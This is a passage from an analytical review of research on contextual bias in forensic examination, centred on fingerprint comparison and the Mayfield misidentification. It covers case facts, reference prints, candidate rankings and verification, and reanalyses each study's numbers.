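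The examiners changed six of their 48 decisions, but later writers often give a higher figure. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) reports that examiners changed 17 percent of their earlier judgments after hearing of a confession or a verified alibi. That figure is correct for the pairs with added information, but the paper leaves out the rate for the pairs without it. The counts for both kinds of pairs can be calculated from the experiment's published design and totals.

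| Pairs | Case fact supplied | No case fact |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult | 3 of 12 changed | 2 of 12 changed |
| Easy | 1 of 12 changed | 0 of 12 changed |
| All | 4 of 24 (17%) | 2 of 24 (8%) |

The case facts can therefore account for at most the difference between 17 and 8 percent, which is two decisions. If the six changes had been scattered at random over the 48 decisions, four or more would have fallen among the pairs with case facts one time in three. The uncertainty is greater than this calculation suggests, because one examiner made three of the six changes.

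Four of the six examiners changed at least one conclusion, but two of their six changes came in comparisons with no context. Pacific Standard reports that all four reached different conclusions after receiving a new context.

The single change on an easy pair suggests contextual bias more strongly than the totals do, though it is only one decision by one examiner. The examiner had earlier declared a match but switched to an exclusion after receiving information that pointed toward exclusion. People seldom reverse themselves on easy comparisons for no reason.

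These results do not rule out an effect from ordinary case facts. If case facts really doubled the rate at which examiners change their minds, that would matter a great deal. An experiment would need roughly 250 independent decisions in each condition, about ten times as many as Dror and Charlton had, to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing a true rate of 17 percent from one of 8 percent.

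### Murder, forgery and emotion

A confession gives an examiner a reason to expect a match. A gruesome crime may affect the comparison by making the examiner want to catch somebody, though it gives no information about whether the suspect left the print.

Dror, Péron and two colleagues tested the effect of emotion on university students' fingerprint judgments in 2005. When two prints were ambiguous, the students were more likely to judge that they matched if the accompanying context was emotional rather than neutral. The emotional context had minimal effect on pairs that clearly matched or clearly didn't. In their review, Curley and colleagues at one point describe the participants as fingerprint examiners, which makes the result look more relevant to casework than it is, because students have no forensic training and no career at stake.

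Lisa Hall and Emma Player, who worked in British law enforcement, tested a similar question on actual examiners in 2008. They gave 70 volunteers from the Metropolitan Police Fingerprint Bureau the same poor-quality partial print on a £50 note, with a full set of prints for comparison. Half learned that the case was a forgery and half that it was a murder. Half of the murder group said afterward that the case had affected them emotionally, compared with 6 percent of the forgery group. The two groups still reached very similar conclusions, and Hall and Player reported that the type of crime had no significant effect on the final decision.

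This is the largest experiment on fingerprint examiners described here, and it is evidence against the simple view that any disturbing detail changes an examiner's conclusion. Dror criticized it in a long letter to the journal. His best point was that participants have to believe a story before it can fully affect them, and volunteers who know they are in a study may not. He also dismissed it as in-house research aimed at defending current practice. Hall and Player replied that the examiners had not known the study's purpose and that their conclusions mattered, not their feelings.

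The conclusions deserved to come first. But each group had only about 35 examiners, all judging a single comparison, so a difference of less than about 30 percentage points in the rate of identification could easily have gone undetected. The experiment also didn't test whether a fact that points to the suspect would have an effect, because neither "murder" nor "forgery" indicates whose finger left the print.

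Dror's position was that some contexts, in some circumstances, may affect some examiners' decisions. That is probably true, but it is so qualified that no single negative result could count against it. It is more useful to ask which contexts affect decisions and how often, and Hall and Player provided some evidence on that. The international panel in the Mayfield case had listed the pressure of a high-profile investigation as a primary cause of the error. Hall and Player's British experiment did not support that diagnosis, although a murder described on paper is a weak substitute for a train bombing that officials feared was the first of several.

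### A DNA mixture with and without the testimony

DNA analysts must use judgment when a sample contains DNA from several people, despite their field's reputation for objectivity. Small or degraded samples produce faint signals, so the analyst has to decide whether a low peak on the chart is a genetic marker or noise.

Dror and Greg Hampikian used a DNA mixture from a real gang rape in a study published in 2011. One of the attackers had testified against another man in exchange for a lighter sentence, and the original analysts had concluded that they could not exclude that man as a contributor. Dror and Hampikian sent the same material to 17 other analysts without mentioning the testimony. Curley and colleagues report that 12 excluded the man and four found the evidence inconclusive, so at most one agreed with the original conclusion.

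None of the 17 analysts in the experiment were told about the plea bargain. Dror and Hampikian compared them with the original analysts, who knew about the testimony but also differed from them in many other ways, such as where they worked and what rules they followed. Stewart and Kukucka summarize this as evidence that analysts formed different opinions if they knew about a plea bargain, which wrongly suggests that some of the analysts in the experiment received the information and others didn't.

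Those differences can be large. In the MIX13 study, 108 laboratories interpreted DNA mixtures from five mock crimes, and their interpretations varied significantly. An earlier exercise with 69 laboratories found less consistency for the minor contributor to a two-person mixture than for the major one. The 17 analysts also disagreed with one another, though all of them lacked the same information. Their disagreement is good evidence that complex DNA mixtures leave room for context to influence interpretation, but whether it did so in the original case is harder to say. Dror and Hampikian could have tested this by telling a randomly chosen half of the 17 about the testimony.

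### What the reviews add

In 2019, Glinda Cooper and Vanessa Meterko of the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, reviewed 29 studies in 14 forensic disciplines. Eleven of the studies concerned fingerprints, and no other discipline had more than three. One of the studies, mentioned in a guest post for CSAFE, tested whether the clothes found with a skeleton could sway an anthropologist's judgment of its sex from the bones.

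Eleven studies gave trained examiners or trainees information about a suspect or a crime, and nine found evidence that it influenced their conclusions. All four studies on knowledge of an earlier decision also found evidence of an influence. *Camera footage and identification testimony undermine the availability of exculpatory alibi evidence* (2023) describes the effects of context on forensic experts as "strong and consistent". Nine out of eleven is fairly consistent, though positive results are easier to publish than negative ones. But a count of positive studies doesn't show how strong the effects are, because a study in which four out of five examiners changed their minds and one with two extra changes out of 24 would both count as positive.

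In *An inconvenient truth*, Curley, Munro and Lages (2020) used the review's findings to argue that the literature is weaker than it looks. Of the 21 studies that tested practitioners, 13 tested fewer than 25. The average number of participants was about 37, but one experiment with 192 practitioners accounted for much of that. None of the 29 studies explained how the researchers randomized the trials. Some participants could have guessed the purpose of the study, and some researchers used statistical tests that were unsuitable for such small samples.

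The complaints about small samples and about participants who can guess the hypothesis are serious, because either problem can make an effect look larger than it is or create one that would not occur in casework. The complaint about missing details of randomization is weaker, because a researcher may randomize properly and fail to describe it. Curley and colleagues, in their longer review, nevertheless took the missing details to mean that the studies were "not proper experiments".

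The best-controlled results on the direction of the bias come from people who are not examiners. Stevenage and Bennett asked students to compare fingerprints after telling them that a DNA test had matched, had not matched or was unclear. News of a DNA match made the students more accurate when the prints matched and less accurate when they didn't, as expected if it made them readier to declare a match in both situations. Unlike the Madrid story, this news pushed toward identification. Kukucka and Kassin found that knowing about a confession also influenced undergraduates' handwriting comparisons.

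Context can also come from earlier cases. Searston, Tangen and Eva gave people feedback on a series of fingerprint comparisons with case details attached, arranged to teach them a false link between the details and the right answer. When familiar details reappeared in a later test, accuracy fell. Working examiners rarely receive such clear feedback, so the effect on the job may be smaller, but experience with certain kinds of cases could still create expectations that don't come from the current case file.

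Newer work has moved toward other fields. *A General Model of Cognitive Bias in Human Judgment and Systematic Review*, by Neal, Lienert and colleagues, was the first systematic review for forensic mental health, where psychologists and psychiatrists assess people rather than traces. Two experiments from 2025 tested members of the public on faces. Stewart and Kukucka showed 149 people a surveillance camera image of a robber and three candidates from a supposed facial recognition search. They randomly described one candidate as having convictions for similar crimes, one as already in prison at the time of the robbery, and one as a former member of the Coast Guard. Participants most often picked the candidate described as having convictions as the robber.

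This result does not clearly demonstrate bias, because the question asked who had committed the crime, and it was sensible to reject a man who could not have done it because he was in prison. The ratings of how closely each face resembled the robber's are a better test of perception. The descriptions had a small effect on these ratings, but the effect fell just short of statistical significance ($p=0.058$). Most participants also did badly on a check of whether they had paid attention to the descriptions.

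In the other experiment, Curley, Breese and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, had 195 people watch short surveillance-style videos and decide whether a face matched the person they had seen. A true statement that the face matched made participants more accurate and more confident. Skill at recognizing faces did not weaken the influence of the statements, but only one participant qualified as a "super-recognizer", so the result is weak evidence of how experts would respond. Curley and his co-authors still consider research on context in forensic judgment to be at an early stage.

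### From the experiments to real cases

Critics and defenders of this research are really arguing about an inference. It can be set out in four premises:

1. Examiners' conclusions about the same evidence shift when the case facts change.
2. The case facts cause the shift, and ordinary inconsistency does not account for it.
3. Evidence in real cases is as ambiguous as the evidence in the experiments.
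4. The case facts that reach examiners in real cases push as hard as those in the experiments.

If all four hold, some examiners have reported conclusions in real cases that they would not have reported had they known less.

Few serious critics now deny that context can shift examiners' conclusions, but the claim was once controversial. In 2007, Martin Leadbetter, chairman of Britain's Fingerprint Society, wrote that an examiner swayed by "stories and gory images" was either incapable of the job or so immature that he should look for work at Disneyland. He assumed that only a bad examiner could be susceptible, but the five experts in the covert study had 85 years of experience among them and are hard to dismiss as bad examiners.

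Causation is harder to establish, at least for fingerprint experts. The covert experiment on five examiners produced a large shift but had no proper control. The six-examiner experiment had a control, but the difference it found could easily be due to chance. Hall and Player randomly assigned their examiners and found no effect, but the context they used did not point to a match. Case facts that pointed toward a conclusion clearly moved judgments in a predictable direction mostly in studies of students. One can reasonably argue from the student studies that context affects judgments, and from the five examiners that training does not make experts immune. But this argument assumes that the ordinary facts that moved students would also move experts, who have so far shown a large shift only in response to an extraordinary one.

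The ambiguity of casework is the best-supported premise. Both covert experiments used prints from real investigations, and examiners disagreed about most of the casework-like pairs that Hicklin and colleagues reanalysed. Examiners change their minds more often on difficult pairs even without case facts. Five of the six changes in the Dror and Charlton experiment concerned difficult pairs, which therefore does not by itself show contextual bias, although researchers often cite it as a sign of bias. Only a comparison of difficult pairs with and without case facts can separate the effect of the facts from the effect of difficulty, and in that experiment examiners made three changes with case facts and two without.

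Real case facts may influence examiners more or less strongly than experimental ones do. No examiner is likely to receive a file that gives the correct answer as plainly as the Madrid story did. But a real confession may be more believable than an invented one, and a real examiner may know the detectives and care about the victim. Examiners see case facts often enough for the effect to matter. Stewart and Kukucka note that examiners often receive information such as a suspect's earlier dealings with the law, and in Britain written crime reports routinely accompanied latent prints at the time of Hall and Player's experiment.

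The Mayfield case also differs from all of these experiments in its timing. Participants in the experiments learned the case facts before giving their answers, whereas the Mayfield examiners learned the incriminating facts only after the laboratory had reported its conclusion. The five experts did not know that they had judged the pair before, so they could contradict themselves without embarrassment. An examiner who has publicly committed to a match may be much harder to dissuade and much easier to reassure. None of these experiments reproduces that situation, in which the inspector general thought that knowledge of the suspect had probably contributed.

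*Science, evidence, law, and justice* (2023) describes a mathematical model by William Thompson in which irrelevant information slightly lowers decision thresholds, markedly increasing the risk of convicting an innocent person. The model can be used to estimate the effect of a shift of a given size, but not how large the shift is in practice.

The evidence therefore makes it likely that case facts alter some conclusions about ambiguous evidence, but it gives no usable estimate of how many. The 17 percent figure does not represent the share of casework decisions that context changes, because there were only six examiners, half of their pairs were difficult by design, and half as many changes occurred without any context.

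A better experiment would follow *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching*, which recommends a control group, equal numbers of same-source and different-source trials, and separate recording of inconclusive answers. It would also use prints of known origin and assign case facts at random, some pointing toward a match and some away from it. It would be hard to recruit enough experts while keeping them unaware of the test. A laboratory that already slips test prints into its ordinary casework could attach different case facts to them, if its examiners had agreed in advance to covert tests of this kind.

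### How much research should go into bias

Some forensic scientists doubt that more such experiments are the best use of money and attention. In 2014, Christophe Champod published an editorial titled "Research focused mainly on bias will paralyse forensic science". He accepted that forensic scientists are vulnerable to bias and that research on it had improved the field, but he asked whether researchers should now move on to building a basic understanding of the traces themselves, such as fingerprints.

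Ten academics and forensic experts, including Risinger, Thompson and Jamieson, replied to Champod in a letter, *Regarding Champod, editorial* (2014), and called the choice between research on bias and research on traces a false one. They wrote that nobody proposed to study only bias, and that anyone who looked at the grants of the US National Institute of Justice or at the leading journals would find plenty of work on traces. Champod himself had recently helped to write a study of fingerprint evidence that the institute had funded. They gave no count of grants or papers, so their reply shows that research on traces existed but not how the money was divided.

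Champod's concern is more persuasive when applied to the Mayfield error. The inspector general could not have learned from any experiment on context how often two people's fingers share ten similar points. Better knowledge of how common particular ridge arrangements are would help examiners with close non-matches, which can mislead them even when they have not heard of a confession. It should also reduce bias, since context misleads examiners most when they have no firm standard for how much agreement is enough.

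Risinger and colleagues agreed with much of this. They thought measurement might make fingerprint comparison so mechanical that the potential for contextual bias would be trivial, but only in the distant future. Until then, they argued, laboratories should control what examiners know. They quoted Andrew Rennison, the former forensic science regulator for England and Wales, who had told a conference that the field needed action on bias rather than more research.

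Champod worried that an examiner cut off from the investigation by such controls might be less useful to the police, for instance in advising them on what to examine. His opponents answered that one scientist can advise the investigators while another, who knows less about the case, does the comparison. Champod also feared that a preoccupation with bias would get in the way of developing objective criteria for a match. His opponents could fairly reply that some leading supporters of information controls had publicly praised statistical work on such criteria.

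Curley and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Rennison's. In their longer review, they wanted realistic and rigorous experiments before anyone made recommendations about forensic scientists' daily work. Their argument is more persuasive for recommendations that require substantial changes. Before a laboratory reorganizes its staff, it has good reason to ask how many errors that would prevent, and nobody can estimate this from the existing experiments. Leaving a confession out of a request for a fingerprint comparison takes almost no effort, so a laboratory can justify it on much weaker evidence.

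Risinger and colleagues gave another argument for withholding the confession that does not depend on the size of any experimental effect. A jury will usually hear about the confession directly. If the confession also helped persuade the fingerprint examiner, the jury will unknowingly count it twice, once as a confession and again as part of seemingly independent scientific evidence.

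## Reading the crime-scene print in the light of the suspect's print

A fingerprint examiner has to see the suspect's print to compare it with the latent print from the crime scene, so a laboratory can't withhold it the way it can withhold a confession. But seeing the suspect's print can bias the comparison. An examiner can reason circularly by reading features into the latent print because they are visible in the suspect's print, then counting the resulting agreement as evidence that the prints match.

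In *Biased and Biasing*, Dror (2025) lists reference materials, such as a suspect's fingerprint or DNA profile, as a source of bias distinct from irrelevant facts about the case. He compares them to the transcript of an audio recording. Jurors who read the transcript first may listen for its words, so he thinks they should hear the recording without it.

Circular reasoning differs from bias caused by case facts. A confession may make an examiner readier to declare a match, but it doesn't show where a ridge should end. The suspect's print shows which features to look for and where, so an examiner can reason in a circle while knowing nothing else about the suspect or the crime.

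Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2014) explain in *Changes in latent fingerprint examiners' markup between Analysis and Comparison* that an examiner has to look back from the exemplar to the latent print to find discrepancies. If the exemplar has a clear ridge ending, she must check whether the latent print has one in the same place. But after seeing the exemplar, she may mistake a smudge there for a ridge ending.

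### Green's 15 points

Of the 15 minutiae that Terry Green charted as matching Mayfield's print, ten corresponded to real features of Ouhnane Daoud's finger. The other five did not, and the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General and its consultants found little or nothing in the latent print to support them without reference to a known print. Two lay at the outer edge of the latent print, where a ridge can seem to end only because the impression does, and Daoud's ridges continued past that edge. Another was a break in a ridge. Neighbouring ridges normally close in to fill the gap around a real ending, but these did not. The last two were very unclear.

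Point 8, at the edge, shows how an exemplar can mislead. The ridges on either side of the point converged sharply in Mayfield's exemplar but ran parallel in the latent print. Green told the inspector general that he considered the two patterns similar enough.

None of the five was among the seven minutiae that Green had encoded for the computer search before he saw Mayfield's print. That alone proves little, because examiners leave out some features when they encode a print. After seeing Mayfield's print, Green also reinterpreted five of the seven minutiae, which is better evidence because there is a record of them from before and after.

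| Point | Green's encoding before the search | His reading after seeing Mayfield's print | Daoud's finger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Split | Ending | Split |
| 5 | Split | Ending | Ending |
| 12 | Split | Ending | Split |
| 13 | Ending | Split | Ending |
| One other | Ending | Ending, one ridge lower | As first encoded |

Four of the five had been right the first time. The inspector general also published a comparison of feature types for six of the encoded points. Green had three of the six types right before he saw Mayfield's exemplar and only one right afterward.

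Endings and splits are easy to confuse in a poor print, and examiners often leave the type open until they make the comparison, so a changed type is neither misconduct nor unusual. But all five changes made the latent print more like Mayfield's, and ordinary inconsistency would probably have made some points less like his.

Green said that when he compared prints, he routinely ignored his encoding and looked at the latent print afresh. No FBI rule forbade this. He was discarding the only reading that the exemplar could not have influenced, and he never had to explain why his first interpretation was wrong. He may have thought of looking afresh as keeping an open mind.

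The five spurious points also brought Green's total to 15, so he did not need the supervisor's approval that the FBI's 12-point rule would have required with ten. This probably did not change the outcome, because Michael Wieners, who would likely have been the supervisor, reviewed the comparison informally and agreed with Green.

Dusty Clark, one of the inspector general's consultants and an advocate of compulsory minimums, thought a 12-point minimum would have prevented the error, because the prints did not really have 12 points in adequate agreement. The inspector general was less confident. Green believed he had 15, so he would have passed the test. A minimum can even encourage circular reasoning. Ulery and colleagues cite a study of British examiners who worked under a 16-point rule and, once they had reached an "inner conviction", used the exemplar to "tease the points out" of the latent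 print.

Circular reasoning can also lead an examiner to dismiss a difference between prints. Kenneth Moses, the court-appointed expert, noticed a break between the upper left of print 17 and the rest, and at first couldn't tell whether one finger had left both parts. He then found two prominent minutiae in the upper left that were missing from Mayfield's prints, and concluded that this part might come from another finger or another person. He left that part out of the comparison because of these two minutiae, which should have counted against the match.

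### Pores and ridge edges

Green and Wieners also relied on Level 3 details, which are pores, ridge edges and tiny dots between ridges. Green marked five areas of agreement on his first charts and cited seven details after the Spanish police objected. Another examiner recalled Green saying he needed this level of detail to make the identification. None of the Level 3 features corresponded to anything on Daoud's finger. Wieners later blamed the error on Level 3 detail.

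The ten real minutiae had at least reflected a resemblance between two men's fingers, whereas the Level 3 agreement was between Mayfield's exemplar and accidental marks in the latent print. Wieners had found one pair of dots "very persuasive". The dots appeared on a rolled print the Army took from Mayfield, but not on a flat impression of the same finger made the same day, nor on the prints from his arrest in 1985. Several of the other details were pores, which occur all along every ridge, so finding one in roughly the right place means little. Stephen Meagher, who later identified Daoud, rated the quality of print 17 at 2 or 3 out of 10 and found no usable Level 3 detail in it.

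A European group of fingerprint experts convened by Interpol had proposed a test for such cases, which it called "fair reasoning". An examiner who dismisses a difference because that part of the print is blurred should also dismiss a similarity in an equally blurred part. The group suggested that an examiner who counts a speck as a pore because it agrees with the exemplar should ask whether they would have accepted the same speck as a real discrepancy had it disagreed.

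The inspector general found no sign that the FBI's examiners had reasoned this way. They marked the specks that resembled something in Mayfield's exemplar and apparently attributed the many others to the ordinary variability of latent prints. Suppose a latent print contains 50 ambiguous specks, each with a one in seven chance of resembling something in a stranger's exemplar. An examiner who marks only the resemblances will find about seven by chance, and they will not be evidence of a match. Green said he had not looked for usable Level 3 detail in print 17 until he was comparing it with Mayfield's print, so the exemplar could determine which specks he took seriously.

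### The closest wrong finger

The ten real points of resemblance are a separate problem, because an examiner could see them without being biased. Even the number of ridges between the points was the same on the two men's fingers.

A computer search makes this kind of coincidence much more likely. Suppose each wrong finger has probability $q$ of resembling a particular latent print closely enough to mislead a careful examiner. In a collection of $N$ wrong fingers, the chance of at least one such close non-match is

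$$1-(1-q)^N$$

if the fingers are independent. Nobody knows $q$, but take one in a billion as an illustration. If detectives suspect an innocent man for other reasons and the examiner compares all ten of his fingers, the chance is about one in 100 million. In a collection of 470 million fingers, it is about 37 percent. The program then puts that finger in front of the examiner. The inspector general concluded that the search had worked exactly as intended when it returned Mayfield.

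Ken Smith recalled that all but one of 25 to 30 wrong identifications began with a computer search, which fits this account. Most of the errors came from local police agencies, and Smith concluded only that candidates from a search need special care.

Withholding case facts would not remove this hazard. Nor would documenting the whole latent print before the search, because an examiner who did so would still find ten minutiae that roughly agreed with Mayfield's. She would need a higher decision threshold for candidates from a large database than for a suspect whom detectives had found by other means. Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, point out that examiners have to make this adjustment by intuition. (AFIS stands for automated fingerprint identification system.)

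In the Mayfield case, the prints happened to be similar, and circular reasoning then made them seem more alike than they were. Green had examined other candidates without persuading himself that any of them matched. The resemblance to Mayfield's print gave him good reason to expect further agreement, and he then used the exemplar as a guide to where to look for it. The number of matching points rose from ten to 15, several doubtful minutiae were reclassified as a different type, and specks were interpreted as pores.

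The same habit usually does no harm when the exemplar comes from the right finger, because the features it leads the examiner to expect are then likely to be in the latent print. An examiner could make correct identifications this way for years without discovering the flaw in the method. A close non-match is dangerous because its initial similarity to the latent print is just as encouraging, but it then leads the examiner to expect features that the true source does not have.

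### What examiners change after seeing the exemplar

In the FBI-funded study by Ulery and colleagues, 170 examiners each received 22 pairs of prints, 17 from the same finger and five from different people. The software first showed only the latent print. Examiners marked its features, rated the clarity of each area and decided whether the print was worth comparing. The software then showed the exemplar and recorded any later changes to the markings on the latent print.

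Every examiner changed some markings. In 90 percent of correct identifications, the examiner added or deleted at least one minutia after seeing the exemplar. The number of minutiae added depended on both the examiner's conclusion and whether the two prints actually came from the same source.

| Conclusion | Minutiae added, same finger | Minutiae added, different people |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | 21.1% | 76.5% (a single comparison) |
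| Inconclusive | 14.4% | 5.1% |
| Exclusion | 8.5% | 4.6% |

The percentages are relative to the number of minutiae examiners had marked beforehand. Examiners did not know which exemplars came from the right finger, yet they added more minutiae when the exemplar did, even if they were finally undecided or wrongly excluded it. The general pattern held among latent prints that the researchers had paired with both kinds of exemplar. The right exemplar most likely led examiners to mark real features that they had earlier missed or left unmarked.

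Many changes were probably harmless. Where three ridges become two in a blurred area, an examiner may be sure that a ridge ends but not exactly where, and the exemplar can help her place the point. Some examiners mark only enough features to show that a print is worth comparing. Others have learned from the makers of search systems not to mark certain areas. A panel of examiners reviewed a small sample of the changes and thought most were reasonable, but occasionally found features that nobody could have detected in the latent print without the exemplar.

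In 72 percent of identifications, examiners changed minutiae even in areas they had rated as clear, a rating that should have meant they were certain which minutiae were present and where. Agreement between examiners about minutiae increased somewhat after they saw the exemplar. This does not necessarily mean they became more accurate, because an exemplar that suggests the same feature to everyone would increase agreement whether or not the feature is in the latent print.

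The study produced one false identification. The examiner had marked 17 minutiae in the latent print, but after seeing the exemplar deleted 16, moved the other and added 13 new ones. These changes were much more extensive than Green's reinterpretation of print 17, yet the examiner rated the comparison "easy". Of the ten other examiners who received the same pair, eight excluded it and two were undecided.

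The same examiner kept none of the original minutiae in 16 of 22 comparisons but made only one false identification. Other examiners also made extensive changes and reached the right answer. A single error is too few to establish a reliable warning sign. Ulery and colleagues concluded that large changes are neither present in most false identifications nor specific to them, though they thought a laboratory could usefully look for examiners whose rate of change is abnormally high.

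Identifications with little supporting detail are more worrying. Examiners made 140 identifications with eight or fewer corresponding minutiae. In 93 of them, the examiner marked at least one of those minutiae only after seeing the exemplar, and in 85, the examiner had marked fewer than six of them during the original analysis. Nearly all of these identifications must have been correct, since only one of the study's 1,696 was wrong. But that reflects how rarely the examiners accepted any wrong exemplar, and few cases in the study can have resembled Mayfield's, in which a search of a vast database had selected the wrong finger because its print resembled the one from the crime scene.

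Marking the agreement in detail may itself encourage identifications. Examiners could judge a latent print good enough to exclude someone but not to identify anyone. When they then compared such a print with the matching exemplar, they still made a correct identification 26 percent of the time, compared with 1.8 percent in the researchers' earlier accuracy study, which did not require markings. On the pairs of prints that both studies used, the rates were 24 percent and 3 percent.

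Ulery and colleagues did not have a group of examiners look at the latent print twice without an exemplar, so part of the increase in minutiae may reflect extra time. Dror, Champod and colleagues (2011), in *Cognitive Issues in Fingerprint Analysis*, examined more directly how a "target" print affects the analysis of a latent print. According to Ulery and colleagues, examiners generally marked more minutiae with a matching exemplar than without one, and much of the effect came from a subset of the latent prints. This supports the idea that the exemplar guides what examiners see, but it does not show that they saw things that weren't there, because the features a matching exemplar leads them to look for are mostly real.

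### Candidate lists and confidence scores

The search program also gives the examiner a ranking of the candidates and often a similarity score for each. These too can create an expectation before the examiner has compared anything, even though they are not features of the exemplar. The international panel in the Mayfield case counted such an influence among the causes of Green's error.

Dror and Wertheim tested this on 23 working examiners who thought they were doing ordinary casework. Each examiner received 160 latent prints of medium or low quality, each with a list of 10 or 20 candidates. Most lists did not contain the right person. In the others, the researchers placed the matching print at the top, near the top, near the bottom or at the bottom. The examiners had to judge every candidate, even after finding a match, for a total of 55,200 comparisons.

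Overall, examiners failed to identify the matching print about as often when it was at the top of the list (26.2 percent) as when it was at the bottom (26.3 percent). Stewart and Kukucka, who cite the version of this work published in 2012, write that examiners more often declared a match to whichever print came first, whether or not it was the right one. The totals in the 2011 report do not support this claim for the matching print.

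Dror and Wertheim found that, in quick comparisons, examiners made more errors when the matching print was not first on the list. Examiners also spent longer on the matching print when it was first. The researchers took this as a sign that the ranking had changed the examiners' expectations. But an examiner who opens a new list has to become familiar with the latent print, and may do much of that during the first comparison, which could also explain the extra time.

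The 49 false identifications clustered in the first two places on the list. In 37 of them, the examiner had reported more than one match on the same list, which cannot be correct and probably came from pressing the wrong button. The other 12 also clustered near the top. In the 20-candidate lists that contained the right print, examiners made four false identifications, all of prints in first or second place, when the right print was further down.

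These four errors could reflect either the candidates' positions on the list or their similarity to the latent print. Dror and Wertheim argued that the errors must reflect a bias toward the top of the list, because a better answer was available lower down. But they describe moving the matching print, not shuffling the others, and the program had ranked the wrong candidates by similarity. Those at the top were therefore probably the closest non-matches as well as the first ones the examiner saw. Only a study that shuffled the wrong candidates could separate the two explanations. They also searched a collection of just over 3,000 people's prints, so their lists probably contained few wrong prints as similar to the latent print as Mayfield's was to print 17.

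In a second experiment, the researchers changed the range of the similarity scores and found that the scores did not affect examiners' decisions about the matching prints.

Stewart and Kukucka assigned cues at random in simulated facial recognition searches that they gave to members of the public. Besides the task with criminal records and alibis, participants completed one in which three candidates had confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. Participants rated each face's resemblance to the robber on a seven-point scale, and the face with the highest score averaged 4.21, compared with 3.58 for the middle score and 3.20 for the lowest. Because of the random assignment, real resemblance can't explain the difference.

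The scores had no effect on whom participants picked. Of the 110 who chose someone, about a third chose each candidate. The pattern was nearly the reverse in the task with biographical details. The details barely changed the similarity ratings, but 51 percent of those who chose someone picked the man with the criminal record, about twice the share for either of the other candidates.

A score may change how alike two faces look, while a criminal record may change how much likeness people require for a match, but the experiment can't establish this. The program's score supposedly measured similarity, so participants may have raised their ratings out of deference to the program rather than because the faces looked more alike to them. The two tasks also used different crimes and different faces, all white in one and all black in the other, and most participants were white.

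Professional examiners may be more cautious than these participants, but many people who use facial recognition in real investigations are untrained. Stewart and Kukucka cite a US government report that found only 5 percent of the FBI agents who used the technology had completed formal training in comparing faces.

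## Knowing a colleague's conclusion: verification and blind verification

An examiner may never notice that a suspect's print has misled her, so laboratories have a second examiner check her work. In ordinary verification, the second examiner knows that the first has declared an identification, while in blind verification he does not know what she concluded.

### What a second examiner can catch

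A second examiner helps only if he does not repeat the first one's mistake, and a print that misleads one examiner is likely to mislead another. In the 2025 accuracy study, examiners wrongly identified 0.2 percent of pairs from different people. If all pairs were equally difficult, two examiners working independently would both make a false identification on about one in 250,000 such pairs. But on the two close non-matches that Koehler and Liu analysed, 16 percent of agencies made the same false identification on one pair and 28 percent on the other.

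Firearms examiners, who compare the marks that guns leave on bullets and cartridge cases, have the same problem. Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, discuss a 2023 proficiency test in which none of the four questioned bullets came from the reference gun. One bullet was easy to rule out. On each of the other three, 18 to 20 percent of answers were false identifications. If an examiner made that error, a randomly chosen colleague had roughly a one in five chance of making it too, even without knowing her answer.

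Second examiners can also catch wrong exclusions. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery and colleagues (2012) found that examiners who judged the same prints again after several months repeated about 30 percent of their own wrong exclusions, and estimated that a different examiner working independently would repeat only 19 percent. A few examiners make a disproportionate share of these errors, so a randomly chosen colleague is likely to be better at avoiding them than the examiner who made the error.

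A skilled colleague's opinion is evidence about the prints, so an examiner who knows the first result has a sensible reason to take it into account. But investigators and courts want the verifier's opinion as additional evidence. If the verifier relied partly on the colleague's opinion, they have less support for the identification than they think. Knowing that the colleague found a match also leads the verifier to expect one and makes it awkward to disagree.

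### How many errors survive: an illustration

The following calculation uses invented round numbers. Suppose a laboratory's examiners make 1,000 identifications, of which 10 are wrong. A blind verifier repeats a wrong identification with probability $r=0.2$ and declines to confirm a correct one with probability 0.1. A verifier who knows the first result simply goes along with it with probability $d$, and otherwise judges the prints as a blind verifier would. The share of wrong identifications that survive is then

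$$d+(1-d)r$$

| Verifier | Wrong identifications that survive (of 10) | Correct identifications not confirmed (of 990) |
|---|---|---|
| Blind ($d=0$) | 2 | 99 |
| Knows the result, defers half the time ($d=0.5$) | 6 | about 50 |
| Knows the result, defers nine times in ten ($d=0.9$) | about 9 | about 10 |

After the blind check, about 1 in 450 confirmed identifications is wrong. With the most deferential verifier, about 1 in 110 is wrong, hardly better than the 1 in 100 before verification.

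The last column shows the drawback of blind verification. The blind verifier disagrees with a colleague 107 times, but only eight of those disagreements concern real errors, and the laboratory has to resolve them all without knowing which eight they are. A manager who judged verification by how few disagreements it produced would prefer the most deferential verifier, even though that verifier catches almost no errors.

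### Does knowing the result produce agreement?

The value of $d$ matters most here, and the best evidence on it comes from firearms casework. In the field study *Cognitive biases in the peer review of bullet and cartridge case comparison*, the second examiner disagreed with the first about the strength of the evidence for 42.3 percent of the proposed conclusions when the review was blind and 12.5 percent when it was not.

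If the cases were otherwise similar, knowing the first result suppressed about 70 percent of the disagreements. With $d=0.7$ in the calculation above, between seven and eight of the ten wrong identifications would pass verification. This estimate is rough because two examiners can disagree about the strength of evidence while agreeing on whose gun fired the bullet. Nobody knows the right answers in real cases either, so the study cannot show how many of the extra disagreements corrected a mistake. But unlike most studies of bias, it measures what reviewers did in their ordinary work.

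In *Testing for potential contextual bias effects during the verification stage*, Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim (2009) found nearly the opposite among fingerprint specialists. They gave 43 specialists the same six comparisons. A control group of 15 received only the prints. Another 12 also received a worksheet of conclusions, supposedly by a trained examiner. The remaining 16 believed the conclusions came from an internationally recognized expert working on a real case, and they saw a copy of his official report.

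Seeing the conclusions made the specialists more cautious. Those who saw them gave significantly fewer definitive answers and significantly fewer wrong answers than the control group, and were more reluctant to declare an identification. The researchers later ran a similar experiment on 86 medical students, who were more easily led and tended to give wrong answers when the worksheet prompted them to.

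This result is a serious objection to the claim that experts rubber-stamp each other's work. It also limits what one can conclude from Cooper and Meterko's review. All four of the review's studies on knowledge of an earlier decision found an influence, but an influence can also make examiners disagree more.

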